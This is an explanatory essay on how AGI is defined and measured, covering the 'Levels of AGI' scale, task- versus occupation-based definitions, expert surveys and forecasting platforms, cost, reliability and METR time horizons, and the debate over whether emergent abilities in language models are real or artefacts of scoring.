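Morris and colleagues proposed a scale, "Levels of AGI", instead of a single threshold. They reviewed nine earlier formulations, from the Turing test to OpenAI's Charter, and derived six principles for defining AGI. Three have come up already: judge what a system can do rather than how it does it, require potential rather than deployment, and measure both generality and performance. A definition should also cover cognitive tasks and "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but physical tasks are optional. The test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, including artistic and social ones, even if artificial puzzles are easier to score. Finally, the definition should mark stages on the way to AGI, much as engineers distinguish levels of driving automation.

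"Levels of AGI" classifies AI systems by performance and generality. It has five performance levels for AI, above a Level 0 for software that is not AI, such as a calculator program.

| Level | Performance required | Example in the narrow column |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
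| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | The protein-structure program AlphaFold |

A system must reach a given level on most cognitive tasks to earn that rating in the general column. Suppose there were 20 such tasks, and a system reached the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 12 of them and the 90th on five of those 12. It would rate as Competent AGI even if it were useless at the other eight. It might still be more broadly skilled than any person, since few people are as good as an average practitioner in 12 specialisms.

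This rule explains why the chatbots of September 2023 rated only as Emerging. Morris and colleagues judged that they wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that systems from around 2024 were still Emerging under this definition. Newer models have since replaced all of these systems. The ratings were rough even then, and Morris and colleagues said that an unambiguous classification would need a standard set of tasks.

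They did not supply a benchmark. They left open which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must pass and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be required. They said that building a benchmark is very complex and should involve people from many organisations and disciplines. Since nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do, they recommended a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. Such a benchmark makes it fairly easy to show that a system falls short, because a critic only has to find things that people can typically do and the system cannot. Showing that a system qualifies is harder, because the testers have to judge that any failures they haven't yet found are too unusual to matter in practice.

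The required share of tasks is also unclear. Morris and colleagues define each level by performance on "most" tasks and would accept a system that passes the majority of the benchmark. But they also expect the right share to be very high, though probably below 100%, because individual people also have gaps in their abilities. A system that passed 60% of the tasks would meet the first standard but not the second.

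The grid has no column between narrow and general, so it treats generality as all or nothing. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* grades generality by levels instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which presents the 2023 framework as a first step, proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. This taxonomy would give testers something more definite to work with, but it replaces a list of tasks with a list of mental abilities.

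Morris and colleagues also placed other people's definitions on their scale, matching Legg's and Suleyman's to Competent AGI and OpenAI's to Exceptional AGI. The OpenAI match seems too demanding. On one reading of OpenAI's Charter, a system slightly better than the typical practitioner at most valuable work would qualify as AGI, yet it could be well short of the 99th percentile that Exceptional AGI requires.

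### How the two definitions are related

The all-tasks definition implies the economic one only with some further assumptions, even though a system that can do everything can presumably do most paid work. Let s(t) be how well the system does a task t, and h(t) how well the human comparator does it. The all-tasks definition requires s(t) ≥ h(t) for every task. The economic definition requires s(t) > h(t) for a set of paid tasks that together make up more than half the value of all paid work.

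A system that only matches people satisfies the all-tasks definition but not the economic one, which requires outperforming them. For the first definition to imply the second, both must also compare the system with the same people, because matching a typical adult at surgery is much easier than outperforming surgeons. If the all-tasks definition covers only cognitive tasks, satisfying it guarantees outperforming people at most valuable work only if cognitive tasks make up more than half of that work. Exempting tasks that require a human raises the same problem. Because the Charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, the tasks must also include working out what needs doing. The all-tasks definition implies the economic one if it requires the system to be strictly better than practitioners at every paid task, including working out what needs doing.

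A system could meet the economic definition without meeting the all-tasks definition. It could outperform people at 51% of valuable work and be hopeless at the rest, as well as at everything people do unpaid. A machine that had mastered most paid work may well master the remaining tasks before long, because the same abilities are useful for both, but this is a prediction about how machines will develop, and the definition doesn't guarantee it.

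The two definitions can differ widely. In a hypothetical economy of ten occupations, each consisting of ten equally valuable tasks, a system might outperform people at nine tasks in every occupation. It would then outperform people at 90% of the work, far more than "most" requires. But it would fail the all-tasks definition, and it could not fully automate any occupation, because each would still need a person for one task. It would also just miss the 2019 survey's threshold of more than 90%.

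Now suppose that all ten failures are in one occupation. The system still beats people at 90% of tasks, but it can do nine of the ten occupations without any human help. If the failures were scattered at random, with an independent 90% chance of success at each task, the system would have a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of succeeding at all ten tasks in an occupation. On average it could then fully automate three or four of the ten occupations. We therefore can't infer much about how many occupations a machine can take over from the share of tasks it can do, unless we also know where it fails.

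Whether the failures fall on the same task also affects how automation would proceed. If the AI fails at the same task in every occupation, such as calming an angry customer, a single advance would make all ten occupations fully automatable. If it fails at a different task in each, automating all ten might take ten separate advances, and the last occupation would become fully automatable only after the hardest of them.

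Once the system can do all 100 tasks, it can do all ten occupations, so the two measures agree. This assumes that an occupation consists only of its tasks. A good manager also knows which task to do next and when to drop one for another, but choosing between tasks is also part of the job, so it could go on the list as an eleventh task.

### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about both tasks and occupations. One question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

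For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. They received responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those they contacted. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that participants were randomly assigned either the question about tasks or the one about occupations. The results are based on 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations.

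Each participant gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The "median date" is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, not the median of the individual answers. That year was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

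*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which had 352 respondents. The newest was published in September 2026, using answers AI Impacts collected in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the survey covers 1,580 researchers and probably underrepresents those at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from. The four surveys gave these median dates.

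| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

This order is odd, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers can presumably do every occupation too. Consistent forecasters should therefore expect full automation of occupations to become feasible no later than full automation of tasks, and perhaps earlier if some tasks belong to no occupation. In all four surveys, the forecast for occupations was at least 56 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so each respondent may have been consistent, but they were assigned at random, so the groups are unlikely to have held such different views to begin with.

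Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point out that the two questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation likely to be among the last replaced. Thinking about specific jobs first may well have made them more cautious about "all occupations".

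Another suggestion is that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". This gets only limited support from the occupations that respondents named as likely to be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematics was the largest group, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, and none of the five largest groups was a manual trade.

Respondents may also have forgotten the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their summary of the 2023 survey, where they write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment. They also describe the question about tasks using the wording of an older survey, which required machines to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a much weaker condition than doing every task better. If researchers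 who study these forecasts can confuse the questions, busy respondents could too.

Two other results from 2023 suggest that the dates are unreliable. AI Impacts asked half the participants for the year in which a given probability would be reached, and the other half for the probability by a given year. For the question about tasks, answers to the first version put the 50% date 17 years away, while answers to the second implied a date 34 years away, although the definition was identical. Respondents also expected long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics to be solved in 27 years, about three years after machines outperform people at every task. These two forecasts are consistent only if "every task" excludes problems that no person has been able to solve. Otherwise, they also suggest that respondents did not work through what "every task" would include.

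The random assignment is good evidence that something in the two sets of questions changed the answers, but it does not show that the difference between "task" and "occupation" did. To test this, AI Impacts could give everyone the same instructions and preliminary questions and vary only the definition.

### Criteria on forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, requires AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, expected it in 2047.

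The panel was forecasting whether most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, and a majority could declare AGI too early or fail to recognise it. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute had previously presented forecasts of the share of panellists who would choose a certain scenario as if they were the probability of that scenario, and it corrected the report after readers objected.

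Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, uses specific tests to settle questions without a panel's opinion. As originally written, its question about the first general AI system required a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The same system also had to assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions across many subjects and solve programming problems typical of job interviews. An easier question, about "weakly general" AI, instead required a less demanding Turing test, a test of language understanding, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. In July 2026, forecasters predicted October 2032 for the harder question and August 2028 for the easier one.

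Sarma and colleagues consider the Metaculus criteria a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI. They suggest the need for a checkable result probably leads to earlier predicted dates, because a specific list of tests is easier to satisfy than a broad idea of ability. A system could pass all four tests in the harder question and still be a poor accountant. But one of those tests, which involves a model car, requires robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute's criterion mostly leaves robotics out, so a system could also meet that criterion and fail the Metaculus tests.

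Comparing these forecasts gives weaker evidence about the effect of wording than the AI Impacts surveys do, because different people made the forecasts at different times. The institute's criterion is easier than AI Impacts' question about tasks in that it covers fewer kinds of work, does not require the machines to be cheaper and accepts the 90th percentile. Yet the institute's experts gave a median date eight years later than the researchers in the 2024 survey, even though the institute counted only futures in which AGI arrives this century. The experts' date is still 48 years earlier than the same researchers' date for the automation of all occupations, the AI Impacts question most similar to the institute's criterion.

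Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews in which 22.3% of 103 researchers thought AGI already existed. The poll defined AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. "A wide range" requires far less than "every", which may explain much of the difference from the other forecasts. But the sample was small, and the poll took place almost two years after the latest AI Impacts survey, by which time AI systems had improved.

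## What "at scale" adds: cost, copies and reliability

In the AI Impacts surveys, machines must do every task both better and more cheaply than people. The words "at scale" in the popular description of AGI add a similar but less clear requirement. They could mean that the system must cost less than a person, work fast enough, run in many copies, stay reliable over long jobs, or already be doing the work in large volume. They don't refer to model scale, which is the size of the model.

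Suppose a program can design a sound bridge but uses $5 million of computing to do it, when an engineering firm would charge $200,000. Nobody would use it, despite its ability. A second program costs $100 per design but gets half its bridges wrong, so every customer still needs an engineer to check the drawings. A third program produces cheap, sound designs, but they go unbuilt because the law requires a chartered engineer's signature.

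Definitions of AGI differ on whether the $5 million program counts. "Top human-Expert Dominating AI", the demanding standard from forecasting models, requires the ability to automate almost all remote cognitive work "given adequate resources", as Sarma and colleagues describe it. The program could count towards that standard, but the AI Impacts wording would exclude it until its price fell.

### The cost of a completed task

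A finished job can cost much more than a single run of the model, because some attempts fail and each one has to be checked. If an attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and a fraction p of attempts succeed, the average cost of a success is (c + v)/p. This assumes that checks catch every failure and that every attempt has the same chance of success.

Suppose a person charges $200 for a job that a model attempts for $10 and completes correctly half the time. If checking each attempt costs $60, a finished job costs (10 + 60)/0.5 = $140, which is less than the person charges. If checking costs $100, the total is $220, and even a free model would only match the person's fee. A program that succeeds half the time can therefore save money where checking is easy, as with code that has automatic tests, but may save nothing where checking takes nearly as long as doing the job.

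Studies disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2026) found moderate evidence that costs were rising for the longest tasks successive agents could manage, even per hour of human work replaced.

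Both can be right, because Epoch AI held the level of performance fixed while Ord let the tasks grow with the models. For example, last year's model might have done a one-hour job for $10, while this year's does the same job for $1 and can also do an eight-hour job, previously out of reach, for $160. The old job now costs a tenth as much, but replacing an hour of human work at the limit of the model's ability costs $20 instead of $10. For a definition of AGI that covers all tasks, Ord's measure is more relevant to the newest and hardest abilities, while Epoch AI's gives some idea of how quickly they might become affordable afterwards. A system could meet the definition's ability requirement some time before it met a price requirement.

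More recent figures show cheaper tasks alongside higher spending. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 5.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company also said the model scored 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. If these figures are accurate, a definition of AGI with a price condition could admit one model and exclude another of similar ability. However, the figures come from OpenAI, which sells the model, and Fable's score covered only 113 of the 122 tasks.

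OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents reached $2,400 a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile it was $23,000. The total bill can therefore be large even when each attempt is cheap. The increase doesn't show that tasks became more expensive, since people usually buy more of something useful when its price falls. The researchers apparently think the agents are worth it. When they were asked what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

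Speed is a separate condition because some answers are useless if they are late. In OpenAI's simulations for *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Forty minutes is fine for paperwork that can be done overnight, but an interpreter or an air traffic controller has to respond in seconds.

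### Reliability over long work

Small error rates add up over a long job. If each of a job's n steps succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

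A system that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail at nearly two out of three 100-step jobs. Cutting its error rate to 0.1% would let it do jobs ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

Real workers notice many of their mistakes. If the system that gets 99% of steps right also caught and repaired nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of its steps would stay wrong, and it would finish 100 steps about 90% of the time. Better error correction may account for much of the recent change in models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced METR's time-horizon measure, attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can do mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

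Errors aren't independent either. A system that misreads the client's brief at step two may carry out the other 98 steps perfectly and still produce the wrong thing. A model may also fail some tasks every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed third, so the (c + v)/p formula overstates how much repeated attempts help.

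The same problem makes consistency scores hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, that would imply about 91% accuracy on a single attempt. But a model that always got the same 62.5% of the questions right and always got the rest wrong would have the same score. An employer would need to check everything the first model did, but could safely give the second the kinds of question it always gets right, once someone had identified them.

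### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizon combines task length and reliability in one number. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

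METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. It estimated the model's 50% horizon at at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above that length were unreliable with its existing tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of about four hours, so requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% shortens the horizon by at least three quarters. Many jobs need far more than 80% reliability. If errors occurred at a constant rate, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of only about 14 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

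The published horizons also have wide margins of error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the estimates rest on only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people new to the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a new hire two hours and might take a colleague who knows the code much less. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

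*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because having people spend weeks on a test is expensive. The models also did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar".

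Results from everyday work are lower. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both figures had at least doubled since March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam calculates that at 80% reliability, agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

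Part of this gap comes from how people estimate task length. Naam notes that an expert in a field may be as much as ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. But even after allowing for the full factor of ten, the extrapolated figure for OpenAI would still be about three times too long. The rest of the gap is probably there because real assignments are messier, though employees may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, which would hold down the success rate. For defining AGI, a week-long horizon on tidy software tasks is good evidence of ability but much weaker evidence that a firm could leave the system alone for a week.

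### Copies and the "country of geniuses"

Once a developer has trained a model, running another copy takes a computer but no further training. Gubrud saw this in 1997, and it is already changing how some people work. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% at least 16. Agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from half a day.

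Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, made copies and speed central to his definition in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He considered "AGI" imprecise and wrote instead of "powerful AI", which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It would use a computer as a remote worker does and carry out assignments lasting hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary. It would have no body but could control robots and laboratory equipment. The computers used to train it could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies could work separately or together.

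By this standard, one artificial genius on a single server would not qualify, although it would meet most definitions based on ability. Amodei's definition therefore depends partly on how much computing power exists and how its owners use it. This suits his aim of working out how fast AI could advance medicine and the economy. A million copies running at ten times human speed could in principle do as much work in an hour as ten million people.

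They could do so only if the work can be split up. METR, making the same point about its tasks, treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a thousand copies could finish them in an hour. Debugging a complicated system can't be split up this way, because each repair reveals the next fault. If 20 hours of a 100-hour project must happen in sequence, no number of copies will finish it in less than 20 hours. Working ten times faster would cut that minimum to two hours, but not if the 20 hours are spent waiting for cells to grow. Amodei accepts that slow experiments, missing data and human institutions would slow his "country of geniuses".

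Copies may also be less useful than the same number of people for catching mistakes. Copies of one model tend to miss the same flaws in a design, whereas engineers with different training often notice different ones. Agreement between copies is therefore weaker evidence that the design is sound. Developers can reduce the problem by training some copies differently or by using a rival's model as a checker, though models trained on similar data may still share faults.

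### Able but unused

"At scale" can also mean that the system is already doing the work widely. Meeting this definition, like meeting the reported profit test, depends on more than the machine's abilities. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. By this definition, AGI could likewise arrive decades after a machine with all the necessary abilities is built. The delay might be much shorter for software, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and a sufficiently capable system might help deploy itself.

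A labour ministry may prefer this reading, because jobs and wages change when firms use a machine. It would be nearly useless to a safety regulator, because a system that can break into power stations is dangerous even while its developer is still testing it. Widespread use is also poor evidence of ability, since firms sometimes buy bad software in bulk.

### One system or a collection

Handling a large volume of varied work doesn't require a single model. A company could use a dispatcher to send each request to the right program in a collection of specialised ones. Dividing work this way often saves money. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol, its cheaper model, comes within half a percentage point of Astra on a coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost per task. Both are broad models, however, and a collection of narrow ones raises the question of whether the whole would count as one AGI.

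One argument for counting a collection of specialised models as AGI is that users would see a single service that did whatever they asked. Morris and colleagues judge a system only by what it can do, so by their principle the number of programs it contains is irrelevant. Human brains also have specialised regions, and people are still considered generally intelligent. The effects on employment would also be much the same whether one model or 5,000 replaced the staff.

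Opponents can reply that the collection would be general only for requests its builders had foreseen. People would have to build another program for each new kind of work, whereas a general system would learn the work itself. Many tasks also need several specialisms at once. A hospital planning a new ward needs advice that considers medicine, building regulations and finance together, and three separate answers may contradict each other. With 100 specialisms there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible trios, far too many to build a program for each.

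A good dispatcher could split the hospital's problem into parts, query the specialists and reconcile their answers. But a dispatcher that could do this for any problem would itself need a broad understanding, and the specialists would be more like its tools. Defenders of the collection can accept this, because they claim only that the whole is general, and the dispatcher is part of it.

The disagreement is then about how the collection handles a task nobody prepared it for. One could test this by giving it unfamiliar work without letting its developers add or retrain anything. A collection that failed would not meet the all-tasks definition anyway, because learning unfamiliar work is one of the things people do. It could still meet the economic definition if the Charter is read as counting programs together.

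## Emergent capabilities as abilities that appear with model size

The popular description of AGI ends with emergent capabilities, which some researchers define by model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Many people instead use the word for any ability that developers did not train for. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) uses it as complexity science does, for behaviour of a whole network that nobody can infer from its parts.

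Wei and colleagues trace the idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that complex systems can gain properties nobody could predict even from exact knowledge of their details. On a plot of score against model size, an emergent ability appears as a flat line at the level of guessing, followed by a steep rise. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, point out that this picture combines claims of sharpness, meaning that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once, and unpredictability, meaning that the flat line doesn't show where the rise will begin.

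An ability's rise can be sudden or unpredictable without being both. If a developer knew that its next model would suddenly be able to break into banks, the developer could prepare. A slow rise that began without warning would surprise the developer at first but leave some time to react.

### The early evidence

Wei and colleagues gathered published results for several families of language models and plotted them against training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. In the main tests, each prompt included a few worked examples, and the models got no further training. The table gives the training compute and model size at which performance on some of the abilities rose above chance.

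| Task | Model | Training compute (operations) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

Smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic, even though their training compute varied by several orders of magnitude. LaMDA, a Google model family, stayed near zero until about 10²³ training operations, over four times as many as GPT-3 needed to improve. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as history, law and mathematics, with four options per question. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

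Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did not beat chance on the standard version, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected this was because the model reads text in only one direction, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change. Its 540-billion-parameter version did much better than its 62-billion-parameter one, using roughly 100 times the compute at which GPT-3 had learned three-digit sums. GPT-3's failure at every size therefore did not mean that larger models of the same kind would fail.

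Some prompting and training methods also started to help only once models reached a certain size. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning step by step, beat asking for the answer directly only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks but helped much larger ones.

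These thresholds changed over time. On 14 of the more than 200 tests in BIG-Bench, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and design may explain this. Another team soon got an 11-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that LLaMA-13B outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. Read literally, the 2022 definition would mean that an ability stops being emergent when someone finds a way to give it to a small model. It makes more sense to apply the definition within one family of models trained in much the same way, and to treat the threshold as specific to that family.

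### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the models had been improving steadily, and that the scoring rules made this improvement look like a jump. Their argument starts from how a language model predicts text. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or a symbol such as a digit. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and about 0.05 if the probability was 0.95.

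Average loss falls smoothly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a power law, loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative constant. Under this law, each tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by the same proportion. The probability of getting a token right is p = e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.

Now suppose the test gives a point only if all L tokens of an answer are correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is about p to the power L, as with the steps of a long job. For a five-token answer, this gives the following results.

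| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that all five are right (p⁵) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Going from the first row to the second removes 1.5 wrong tokens per answer and adds 30 percentage points to the score, while going from the second to the third removes half as many wrong tokens and adds about 44 points. The score can therefore rise faster even if the model itself is not improving faster.

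A small test exaggerates the effect. With p at 0.3, the model gets a five-token answer right about once in 400 attempts. It would have a 78% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, and an observer who saw that score would conclude that it could not do the task at all. Gaps between model sizes exaggerate the effect further. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could use had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so steady improvement between the last two would look like a sudden jump.

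Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is a single choice. The usual score is one if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and zero otherwise. If the probability of the correct option rises from 24% to 30% while that of the leading wrong option falls from 28% to 26%, the score on that question goes from zero to one, although the probabilities have changed only slightly.

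### Three tests of the scoring explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first had the GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they required the whole answer to be correct, performance jumped with model size for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model beat chance when the whole answer had to be correct. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

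"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench and found possible jumps in performance with model size under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two rules, the multiple-choice score and a requirement that the output match the target exactly. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when its answers were rescored with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

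In the third test, the researchers tried to create sudden jumps in the measured ability of image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. One set of small networks compressed photographs and reconstructed them. As the networks grew, their average error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose sharply. Another set learned to classify handwritten characters, and an "emergent" ability appeared when the networks scored a point only for classifying every image in a sequence correctly.

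The arithmetic result is the most convincing of these, because the answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed. The image-model results prove that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that this happened with language models. The significance of the 92% figure depends on how often testers use those two rules. If 90% of all BIG-Bench results came from them, it would be unremarkable. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the jumps did not appear under the other rules.

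"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also argues that a few apparent jumps could be due to chance, because about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations (the paper's own rounded figure is a million). It explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to be "mirages".

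The strict score is the right measure for many purposes. A tax bill with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. For someone who needs correct answers, models become useful over a fairly short range of sizes as the score rises from 3% to 77%, even though the chance of getting each token right rises gradually. "Mirage" therefore fairly describes the supposed sudden change inside the model, but not the change in what people can do with it.

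### Jumps under continuous scores

Wei and colleagues considered in 2022 whether scoring methods explain the jumps, and called this explanation incomplete at best because they also saw jumps on classification tasks such as MMLU and Word in Context. Multiple-choice scoring is also all or nothing, but that doesn't fully answer their objection. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, and if each went from wrong to right at a different model size, the average score would rise smoothly. A jump in the average requires many questions to change at about the same size, which suggests that the models learned something those questions have in common.

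Du and colleagues looked for such changes by comparing models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight benchmarks, including general knowledge and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on these stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, where a model gives the right token a geometric average probability of roughly 11%.

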